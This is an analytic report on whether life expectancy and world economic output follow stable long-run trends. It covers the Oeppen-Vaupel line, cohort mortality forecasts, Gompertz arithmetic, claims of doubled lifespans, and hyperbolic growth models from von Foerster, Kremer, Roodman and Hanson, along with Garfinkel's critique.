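Oeppen and Vaupel tracked women's best-practice life expectancy, demographers' term for the highest national life expectancy in a given year, from 1840 to 2000. It rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. A straight line with a slope of 0.243 years per calendar year, or about 2.5 years per decade, accounts for 99.2 percent of its variation. The line for men is nearly as straight but less steep, at 0.222.

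A straight-line rise in life expectancy counts as neither acceleration nor slowdown. Oeppen and Vaupel were mainly concerned with the absence of a slowdown, because experts had repeatedly announced limits that people soon exceeded. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated a ceiling of 64.75 years, which non-Maori women in New Zealand had already passed in 1921. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without major breakthroughs against ageing, and Japanese women exceeded that in 1996. On average, populations broke such limits five years after publication. Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that forecasters should extend the line, which would take record life expectancy to 100 years around 2060.

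Life expectancy has since risen more slowly than the line predicts. The line implies about 91 years for 2026, but the UN projects 88.2 for Japanese women, the highest figure for any large country. That would be a rise of about 1.3 years per decade since 2000, roughly half the earlier pace. Reaching 100 by 2060 would now require a rise of 3.5 years per decade. The cautious forecasts were less accurate, however. In 1997, Japan's official projection for 2050 was 82.95 years for both sexes combined, and the country is already at about 85.

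Demographers had also questioned the linear trend before the data departed from it. In *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, Vallin and Meslé (2010) re-examined the data, extended them further back, and found several segments with different slopes, which they attributed to different kinds of progress. In their account, the fight against infectious disease raised life expectancy quickly, and the later "cardiovascular revolution", which reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke, raised it more slowly. A single line fitted across both periods averages the two rates. They therefore find that the rise in life expectancy accelerated when progress against infections took hold, and later slowed.

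The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the line reflects a general capacity to reduce deaths, with new methods arriving as old ones are exhausted, the safest forecast is that the line will continue. If each segment depends on a particular set of innovations, the next slope depends on innovations that nobody can yet describe. Vallin and Meslé think a life expectancy of 100 is achievable but say that no one knows when it might come. The shortfall since 2000 favours the second reading, though 26 years is short compared with 160.

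### The slowdown in rich countries

Gains in life expectancy slowed further in many rich countries in the 2010s. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*, a review of the UK, Germany and other high-income countries, dates the slowdown to around 2012. In North America, life expectancy rose by 1.9 years between 2000 and 2010 but by only 0.3 years between 2010 and 2019.

*Faltering mortality improvements at young-middle ages in high-income English-speaking countries* examined six countries and attributed the slowdown in life expectancy gains in five of them, all but Ireland, mainly to stagnating or rising death rates among young and middle-aged people. Suicides and drug poisonings are a large part of why people born there since the 1970s have fared worse than people of the same age in other rich countries. These deaths do not indicate a biological limit to lifespan, and better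 policy could reverse the trend.

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024) argue that there has been a more fundamental slowdown. They analysed death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, slightly steeper than Oeppen and Vaupel's line, and found that gains had slowed overall since 1990. They think at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to survive to 100, unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing.

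In sharp contrast, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher argued in a 2021 paper that most people born since 2000 in the longest-lived countries will live to 100 if past progress continues, according to the University of Southern Denmark. Much of the disagreement is over whether that progress can continue. Olshansky and colleagues doubt that death rates can keep falling at their past pace without treatments for ageing itself.

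Another reply concerned the choice of measure. Olshansky and colleagues used period life expectancy, which a temporary setback can lower without shortening most people's lives by much. In a more optimistic commentary in the same volume of *Nature Aging*, Jdanov and Jasilionis looked at birth cohorts, whose life expectancy had risen steadily. But the cohorts with nearly complete records were born before the Second World War, so it was unclear whether later ones would do as well.

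### Later cohorts

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) addressed that question for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. The 1900 cohort had a life expectancy of 62 years and the 1938 cohort one of 80, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Cohort Life Expectancy is no Longer Rising as Quickly* (2025). In the leading country, women gained 0.46 years with each successive birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

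For younger cohorts, Andrade and colleagues combined the death rates already observed with forecasts for the remaining ages. The best known of their six methods, Lee–Carter, models the death rate m at age x in year t as

log m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t).

Here a(x) is the usual pattern of mortality by age, k(t) is a single index of mortality that falls over time, and b(x) is how strongly mortality at each age responds to that index. The forecaster extends k(t) and calculates death rates at every age from it. Three other methods, including the UN's, also forecast by calendar year. Andrade and colleagues then selected the death rates each cohort would face as it aged. The remaining two methods forecast cohorts directly. All six methods forecast slower gains in life expectancy.

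| Method | Leading country: years gained per birth year | Reduction | Median country: years gained per birth year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend continued | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| CP-splines | 0.29 | 37% | 0.23 | 52% |
| C-STAD (cohort) | 0.28 | 39% | 0.27 | 44% |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 41% | 0.22 | 54% |
| Compositional data analysis | 0.24 | 48% | 0.27 | 44% |
| United Nations 2024 | 0.23 | 50% | 0.20 | 58% |
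| Linear Lee–Carter (cohort) | 0.22 | 52% | 0.23 | 52% |

No cohort born by 2000 reaches a life expectancy of 100 years under any of these methods. Life expectancy still rises substantially, by roughly two and a half to three and a half months per birth year.

Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about life expectancy, and these methods may be too. Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are known. Lee–Carter underestimated life expectancy in the leading country by 2.4 years on average. For the cohorts born in 1939–58, its forecasts fall 3.0 years below the old trend, so an error of the same size would explain 79 percent of the shortfall. CP-splines missed by 0.4 years, which would explain 13 percent of the shortfall. The two methods that showed no consistent underestimation, CP-splines and C-STAD, also give the mildest slowdowns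 for the leading country, so a slowdown of somewhat under 40 percent is more credible than one of 50 percent.

The strongest evidence of a slowdown comes from observed mortality before age 20. In Switzerland, often the leading country, the average gain in life expectancy per birth year drops from 0.52 years for the 1900–1938 cohorts to 0.20 for the later ones. Ages 0 to 5 account for 54 percent of that drop, because falling mortality among small children contributed 0.24 years per birth year for the earlier cohorts and 0.07 for the later ones. Ages 5 to 20 account for another 16 percent. Everyone in the study had already reached 20, so about 70 percent of the slowdown has been observed and does not depend on forecasts.

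Andrade and colleagues also doubled the forecast rate of improvement. The contribution from people over 60 was then nearly twice as large as for the earlier cohorts, but the Swiss gain rose only to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below 0.52. Doubling the rate allows generously for ordinary progress, but not for a treatment that slows ageing. Andrade and colleagues say their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit, and that medical breakthroughs could take death rates far from the forecast.

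### What a fall in death rates buys

Under a rule from demography, a 1 percent fall in every death rate raises life expectancy by about 1 percent of the average number of years that people lose by dying when they do. Suppose a quarter of people die in infancy and lose 60 years each, while the rest die in old age and lose 10. The average loss is 22.5 years, so a 2 percent fall in all death rates adds about 0.45 years. Once nearly everyone dies in old age, the average loss is about 10 years and the same 2 percent fall adds only 0.2, so life expectancy can rise less than half as fast even when medicine progresses at the same rate.

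The gain then stops shrinking. In adults the risk of dying rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age, a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* notes that models of this kind closely match observed death rates. With an increase of 10 percent per year of age, the death rate at age x is

m(x) = m₀ × 1.1^x.

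Because 1.1 multiplied by itself about 7.3 times gives 2, each halving of death rates adds about seven years if few people die young. (A doubling of risk every eight years corresponds to a rise of 9 percent per year of age.)

For death rates that fall by a fraction r every year, the yearly gain in life expectancy is

gain = −ln(1 − r) / ln(1.1).

| Yearly fall in death rates | Years gained per decade | Time needed to add 75 years |
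|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 710 years |
| 2% | 2.1 | 350 years |
| 5% | 5.4 | 140 years |
| 9.1% | 10 | 75 years |
| 20% | 23 | 32 years |

If death rates fall by a steady 2 percent a year, life expectancy rises by about 0.2 years per calendar year, which is not far below the slope of Oeppen and Vaupel's line. The slower rise among Japanese women since 2000 corresponds to a fall in death rates of about 1.2 percent a year.

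The same arithmetic explains why curing a single disease would add less to life expectancy than one might expect. People saved from one cause of death are still old, and their risk of dying from the others keeps rising. WHO estimates that ischaemic heart disease, the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, killed about 9.5 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023. If it causes that share of deaths at every adult age, eliminating it would cut death rates by 16 percent and add 1.8 years to life expectancy. On the same assumption, eliminating all noncommunicable diseases, which cause 74 percent of deaths, would add about 14 years.

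### Doubled lifespans and escape velocity

Dario Amodei predicts in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75.

The historical trend does not support Amodei's prediction of another doubling. Much of the first doubling came from reducing child deaths, a gain that cannot be repeated. Adding another 75 years by reducing adult death rates would require halving them about ten times, to less than a thousandth of their present level. Reducing them by 2 percent a year for a century would add only 21 years. Even if AI delivered all of that progress in a decade, life expectancy in the healthiest countries would be a little over 105. That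 would be by far the fastest rise ever recorded, but well short of a doubling. Amodei also argues that drugs have already lengthened the lives of rats considerably, and his prediction depends much more on that argument than on the historical trend.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expects "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when medical progress would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey made an early case for the idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). In the Gompertz example, death rates at every age would have to fall by 9.1 percent a year, between four and five times the 2 percent pace, and keep falling. That decline would exactly cancel the 10 percent increase in risk that comes with being a year older.

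Escape velocity in this sense would hold each person's yearly risk of dying where it was when the process began, so people would still die. Someone with a risk of 1 percent a year would live another 100 years on average, while someone with a risk of 10 percent would live another 10, which is why the starting date would matter a great deal for the very old.

Curing diseases one at a time is unlikely to sustain falls of 9 percent a year in the risk of dying, since each cure removes only part of the total risk. Slowing the rise in risk with age is more promising. In a population where life expectancy is 80 and nearly everyone reaches 30, life expectancy would be about 115 if the risk of dying after 30 rose by 5 percent per year of age instead of 10. Reaching 150 would require a rise of only about 3 percent. Alternatively, a treatment could periodically repair the damage of ageing and return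 a 70-year-old's risk to that of a much younger person.

Some animal research points in this direction. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of life extension, cites the finding that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms. It also mentions clearing senescent cells, which no longer function and inflame the tissue around them, and reprogramming adult cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, also from 2025, doubts that any prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like. One of its authors, a specialist in cancer cell biology, worries about the side effects of partially reprogramming cells throughout the body. Results in worms are also weak evidence about humans, who already live far longer than most mammals of their size and may have fewer easy improvements left.

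Past rates of progress cannot rule out such a break, because they come almost entirely from preventing or treating particular causes of death. No treatment has yet visibly lowered national death rates by slowing ageing, so the record cannot show how much one would add to life expectancy. Pessimistic forecasters usually make the same exception. Dublin excluded "radical innovations" from his ceiling in 1928, and Olshansky and colleagues limit their conclusion to a world in which medicine cannot markedly slow ageing. The record is a good guide to continued progress of the familiar kind, which would add one to two and a half years per decade in the leading countries. Anyone predicting a doubling needs evidence that a treatment slows or reverses ageing in humans.

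## Did growth accelerate over the last ten thousand years?

By the usual estimates, world output grew by less than 0.1 percent a year until about 1000 CE and has grown by almost 4 percent a year since 1950. Researchers disagree about whether growth rose smoothly as the economy got larger or jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. The steady growth of the twentieth century may be a pause in a very old trend that could resume, but only if the rise was smooth.

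### The doomsday curve

The idea of a smooth trend became widely known through von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday*, a paper that the journal *Science* published in November 1960. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, covering more than two thousand years, and found that it ran to infinity in late 2026. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the fitted curve as

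N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster picked Friday, 13 November 2026 from that range because it was his birthday.

Behind the curve is an equation that later writers applied to output as well. With y for the size of the population or economy,

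dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), so the growth rate is s × y^B.

This is the formula dY/dt ∝ Y^c from the start of the report, with c = 1 + B.

To see why any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date, follow x = y^(−B) instead of y. As y grows, x shrinks, and a line of calculus turns the equation into dx/dt = −sB. The right-hand side is constant, so x falls in a straight line and must reach zero. At that moment y is infinite. The time left is

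time to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate).

With B at 1 and growth of 2 percent a year, the curve reaches infinity in 50 years. In von Foerster's curve B is almost exactly 1, so each doubling takes half of the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 33 years and the one after that about 17. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

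The table compares the curve with the population estimates that the economist David Roodman later compiled, in billions.

| Year | Von Foerster's curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1820 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993. That is true of the population level, but the curve's growth rate was too high by the mid-1970s. World population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and then dropped below the 1.9 percent that the curve required by that point. The level stayed close for longer because the curve was 8 percent too low in 1960 and then rose too fast, crossing the true figure in the early 1990s.

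When the date arrived, there were a little over 8 billion people, and their number was growing by about 0.8 percent a year. At that pace the next doubling would take 87 years. Cohen argues that von Foerster's forecast failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the old hyperbolic pattern but forecasts that population will peak in 2030 rather than become infinite. That looks too early for a population still growing by about 0.8 percent a year.

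Demographers disliked the paper even though von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reprints part of a report in *Science*, includes their objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. It also quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who calls the failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. That seems right for population, but later researchers projected output to infinity, and output does not depend only on births.

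### Ideas, output and people

A curve that fits the data is more convincing if there is a mechanism to explain it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, published a model in which a larger population leads to faster growth. The model has three steps.

If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Unlike a field or a plough, an invention can be used by everyone at once, so a large population does not have to divide it up. The growth rate of technology is then g × N, where N is population and g is a constant.

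In Kremer's model, ideas raise output, but land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Output is A × N^α, where A is the level of ideas, N is the number of workers, and α is below 1.

When harvests improve, more children survive, and population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Better technology therefore produces a larger population instead of a richer one. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798.

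If income per person always returns to the same level, N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Take α = 2/3. A 1 percent improvement in technology then supports 3 percent more people, and those people raise the rate of invention by 3 percent. Putting the links together gives

growth rate of N = g/(1−α) × N,

which is the doomsday equation with B equal to 1. Kremer fitted a more flexible version to population estimates running from one million BCE to 1960. His B was 1.22, so growth rose somewhat more than in proportion to population.

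The loop depends on higher incomes leading people to have more children, so it broke when richer parents began to have fewer. For the period before that, the model helps explain why thousands of years of invention greatly increased the population but left most people about as poor as their ancestors.

### Roodman's fit to world output

The most careful statistical version is Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He used output instead of population because he thought output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. His preferred series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices.

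Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated the deviations as errors. Roodman let history itself be random. In his model the change in output Y over an instant dt is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + random shock.

The s term is the doomsday equation, and δ allows for a steady loss of productive capacity, which turned out to be tiny. The shocks grow with the economy, and their effects last because later growth starts from the output left after each shock. A plague can delay takeoff by centuries, and an early invention can bring it forward. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) presents twenty simulated histories, of which one takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

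The best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than nearly certain, but the chance that a path never reaches it is about 1 in 10^69. On the smooth part of the curve, growth passes 30 percent a year about seven years before output reaches infinity.

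Other studies found similar numbers. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world GDP from the year 1 to 1973 followed a "quadratic-hyperbolic" curve. On this curve, GDP is proportional to one over the square of the time left before the critical date, which corresponds to B = 0.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, place the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. These studies rely on overlapping sets of historical estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

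### The curve against the record

With B at 0.55, an eightfold rise in output should multiply the growth rate by 8^0.55, or about 3.1. In Roodman's own data, output in 2019 was nearly nine times its 1960 level, so growth should have more than tripled. Instead, it fell from 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.6 percent in 2010–19.

Starting in the 1960s makes the test harsh, because that decade was unusually good. But starting in 1870–1913 makes little difference, since the earlier comparison of that period with 1973–2001 implied a B of only about 0.14.

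The next table does this for the whole series. The last column is the average growth rate that Roodman's fitted equation, without its random shocks, gives over the same range of output. All figures are in percent per year.

| Period | Estimated growth | Growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
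| 1500–1820 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The curve uses only a handful of parameters and matches the overall rise in growth rates, from a few thousandths of a percent to several percent. It fits individual periods much worse. Growth was slower than the curve predicts throughout the Middle Ages, faster from 1820 to 1973, and slower again afterwards.

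Roodman found the same pattern with a formal test. He fitted the model only to the data before a given date, simulated thousands of paths forward, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier data predicted. The four values since 1990 were low in their predicted ranges. When he fitted the model to all the data at once, each observation from 1960 onward ranked lower in its predicted range than the one before. If the model were correct, successive rankings would be unrelated, but his statistical test rejects that.

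This affects the 2047 date because the model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using recent growth. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7 percent a year, twice the actual rate. The time until output becomes infinite is 1 / (0.55 × the growth rate), which is about 26 years at 7 percent, close to Roodman's median. Starting from the actual 3.5 percent gives 52 years and a date in the early 2070s. Even this later date assumes that growth starts rising along the curve immediately, though it has not done so for half a century.

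The forecast date has also moved later. Roodman's model gives a median date for infinite GDP of 2031 with data ending in 2000 and 2047 with data ending in 2019, in each case about thirty years after the data end.

Roodman does not take the infinity literally, and quotes Johansen and Sornette's view that such points are absent from reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". He names several things the model leaves out. Real investment takes time, so growth of 1 percent an hour makes no sense even if the equation allows it. People would change how much they save and invest as growth sped up. The economy also depends on natural resources. In a simulation of a related model, Roodman let economic activity use up a resource that renewed slowly. The economy accelerated as before, then the resource collapsed and output fell to zero. He concludes that an economy whose growth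 feeds on its own size is unstable and could end in a boom or a crash.

### Hanson's growth modes

The nineteenth century fits better if growth came in stages. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats the economy as a combination of sectors that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing sector can be too small to notice for a very long time, but once it is larger than the rest, the whole economy grows at its pace.

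Hanson tried two ways of combining the sectors. One simply adds them up. The one he prefers is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the old sector, y is the new one, and a controls how abruptly the new sector takes over. A high value of a gives a sharp switch and a value near zero a slow one. He fitted it to a series going back two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
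| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

In Hanson's fitted formula, the switch to farming is sharp and the switch to industry is very gradual. He finds this plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and better machines helped farmers. The formula's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. However, Hanson's formula should fit more closely because it has more parameters.

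Hanson derives the forecast by dividing each growth mode's doubling time by that of the next. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting had, and industry doubles it about 140 times as fast as farming did. He also counted the step from the growth of animal brains to hunting, a factor of about 160. If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, its doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In one of his illustrations, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it did over the previous two million years.

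The timing is much less certain. If each mode lasts until it has multiplied output as much as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived by 1996. Counting only growth within the period when a mode dominates gives a date of 2067 or 2075. Using brain growth as the precedent gives 2072 or 2120. In the simpler version of the model, which needs four terms to fit the data, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

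Hanson checked the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting twentieth-century output. Output rose 37-fold. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise, and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold.

The preferred formula fits growth since 2000 less well. If farming and industry contributed equally in 2020, growth should have been halfway between their rates, at about 5.5 percent a year, and rising toward almost 12 percent. World growth has averaged 3.4 percent since 2000 and shows no sign of such a rise. Separate growth modes fit the distant past better than a single curve does, but Hanson's version, like the single curve, predicts more acceleration than has occurred.

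Hanson's extrapolation also rests on three ratios, one of which compares brain sizes with economic output. His forecast that the economy will double about every two weeks looks precise only because these ratios happen to be similar. Hanson admits that it is hard to see how an economy could grow that fast, but argues that a forecast of industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to a preindustrial farmer.

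### How ancient output is estimated

Nobody recorded world output in 3000 BCE, so every figure for it is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of output per person.

For population before 1500, Roodman uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones used Roman and Chinese censuses where they could, and elsewhere estimated how many people a given kind of farming could support. "We haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." Other scholars' totals rarely differ from one another by more than 30 percent, but they aren't fully independent, because the scholars adjusted and copied each other's figures.

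For income, Roodman assumes 400 dollars a year per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier. That is Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. Multiplied by 4 million people, it gives the 1.6 billion dollars with which the series begins. Maddison's own estimates supply 467 dollars for the year 1 and 453 for the year 1000. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income changed in step with population. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, his rule adds about 10 percent to income for every tenfold rise in population:

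| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | World output (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 (assumed) | $1.6 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 (interpolated) | $2.0 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 (interpolated) | $22 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 (Maddison) | $78 |

Of the 36 output figures in the preferred series, 21 are for years before 1500, and only two of those use an income that Maddison estimated directly. The other 19 are population guesses multiplied by an income per person that barely changes. The interpolation can also produce errors in a known direction. Historians think income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 along with population.

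The main rival series, by the economist Brad De Long, uses a different method to estimate income. De Long measured how income and population growth moved together from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, then applied that relationship to the previous million years. This method gives a rise in income from 404 to 494 dollars over the first millennium CE, whereas Maddison later found a slight fall over the same period.

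Population figures from before farming are even less reliable. Kremer and Roodman rely on Edward Deevey's 1960 *Scientific American* article. Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as forty-year-old speculations and replaced them with other estimates, including Kenneth Weiss's figure of half a million people. Roodman then noticed that the area and population density Weiss stated multiply to 9.65 million, about twenty times as many. When asked, Weiss quickly assumed that his paper contained an error.

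### Do the weak data change the result?

Roodman tested how much his conclusions depend on these choices. The table gives his main estimates and the variations.

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
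| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, ancient output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, ancient output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Across the four main samples, the date ranges from 2041 to 2073. Roodman mildly prefers the decade figures because yearly data include booms and recessions that soon reverse, and those reversals can make the model underestimate the link between size and growth. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because the earlier numbers are highly conjectural and language may have changed how ideas spread. Oddly, with the full series and yearly modern data, the model implies a 98 percent chance that humanity never takes off.

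B stays well above zero in every row, so the finding that growth has risen with size does not depend on any one choice. But the checks on ancient output are less demanding than they appear. Roodman lowered the figure for 10,000 BCE to 37 percent of its original value and the figure for the year 1 to 47 percent. Because both fell by similar proportions, growth between the two dates hardly changed. The test shows that the level of ancient output matters little, but not what would happen if only one figure were wrong.

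Whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 can depend on a single population estimate. On the standard numbers, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064 percent a year from then until 1500, a clear acceleration. If there were 252 million people in the year 1 instead of 168 million, the two rates would be 0.041 and 0.037 percent, and there would be no acceleration. An error of that size is well within the 75 percent uncertainty that Roodman adopts for that year when weighting the data.

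### One jump or a long climb?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used these weaknesses to make the fullest case against the smooth trend. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but denies that the earlier data show the growth rate was already rising in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. If so, a curve fitted to them mostly reproduces that book's guesses.

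Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had not used, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. Most of it did not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and the best-grounded series were weakly in tension with it. He found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth once a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, and that histories of agriculture attribute less premodern growth to invention than the model requires.

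Roodman's formal test rejects constant exponential growth over twelve thousand years, a hypothesis that hardly anyone holds. Garfinkel's most important point is that this result doesn't help decide between the smooth trend and a single large transition from slow growth to fast. He thinks the transition fits at least as well.

A commenter on Garfinkel's post concedes that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argues that the smooth trend is better supported without them than Garfinkel supposes. Excluding them removes evidence on both sides, because the slow growth of that period was also one of the main pieces of evidence against the smooth trend. In the data since 1500, growth visibly rose over several centuries rather than all at once. The commenter adds that a series of separate exponentials has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is less impressive. Another participant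 found this last argument only mildly compelling and preferred concrete accounts of what caused each shift.

The reply is right that the Industrial Revolution was gradual. In the table of growth rates, the rise from 0.3 percent to 2 percent took more than a century. But Garfinkel's transition also spans centuries, so the two sides make similar predictions for the period with good data. They differ on the millennia before 1500, for which the data are close to useless. Better archaeology might eventually settle the question. For now, the long record shows that growth accelerated, but not whether the acceleration followed a law.

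Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, asked how much would change if Garfinkel were right. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, his best guess is that the historical record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. If better data ruled that out, he argues, the main alternative would be a series of distinct growth modes, and a world that has already switched to a faster mode might do so again. He points to Hanson's forecast, which is about as dramatic as Roodman's but doesn't assume a smooth trend.

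Karnofsky accepts that this retreat would make his wider argument somewhat weaker. Nothing in the theory requires growth modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed, so he regards Hanson's extrapolation as only a best guess. The problem seems more serious for anyone who wants to forecast a date. A smooth curve, if it were real, could be used to estimate roughly when growth should explode. One or two past jumps show that growth rates can change by a factor of ten or more, but they give almost no information about when the next change will come, or whether there will be one.

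## Why has growth been so steady in the richest economies?

Growth rates in the leading economies rose for a long time but had stopped rising by about 1900. Electricity, antibiotics and computers each changed daily life, yet American output per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones writes that models should explain why the growth rate is 2 percent rather than 10, and that growth economics has only partly succeeded in doing this.

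### Why a constant rate is surprising

In the formula dX/dt ∝ X^c, growth is exponential only if c is exactly 1. The lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023) reduce growth theory to this point. Every model that produces steady growth contains a quantity that grows in proportion to itself, and models differ mainly in what that quantity is. Robert Solow chose technology and simply assumed its growth rate. Robert Lucas chose workers' skills, Paul Romer chose ideas, and Jones chose population.

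The table shows how much the exponent matters for an economy that starts with growth of 2 percent a year.

| c | Growth rate after 150 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 1.1 | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | output becomes infinite after 100 years |

The American record rules out the exponents in the first and last rows, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1. Growth of 1.8 percent before 1913 and 1.3 percent since 2000 would fit 0.9 fairly well. Either way, we still need to explain why the exponent is close to 1.

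Roodman thinks standard theory doesn't explain why growth has been so steady. If a model lets every input respond to output, including technology and population, steady growth essentially never occurs. It appears only when the modeller sets the growth rate of some input outside the model. Davidson found that most of the models behind forecasts of world output to 2100 do this, by assuming that technology advances at a constant percentage rate and taking population from projections such as the UN's. A forecast of steady growth from such a model is therefore not independent evidence that growth will be steady.

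### When richer people stopped having more children

The best explanation of why growth stopped accelerating is the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Davidson dates the break in Kremer's loop between people and ideas to around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children.

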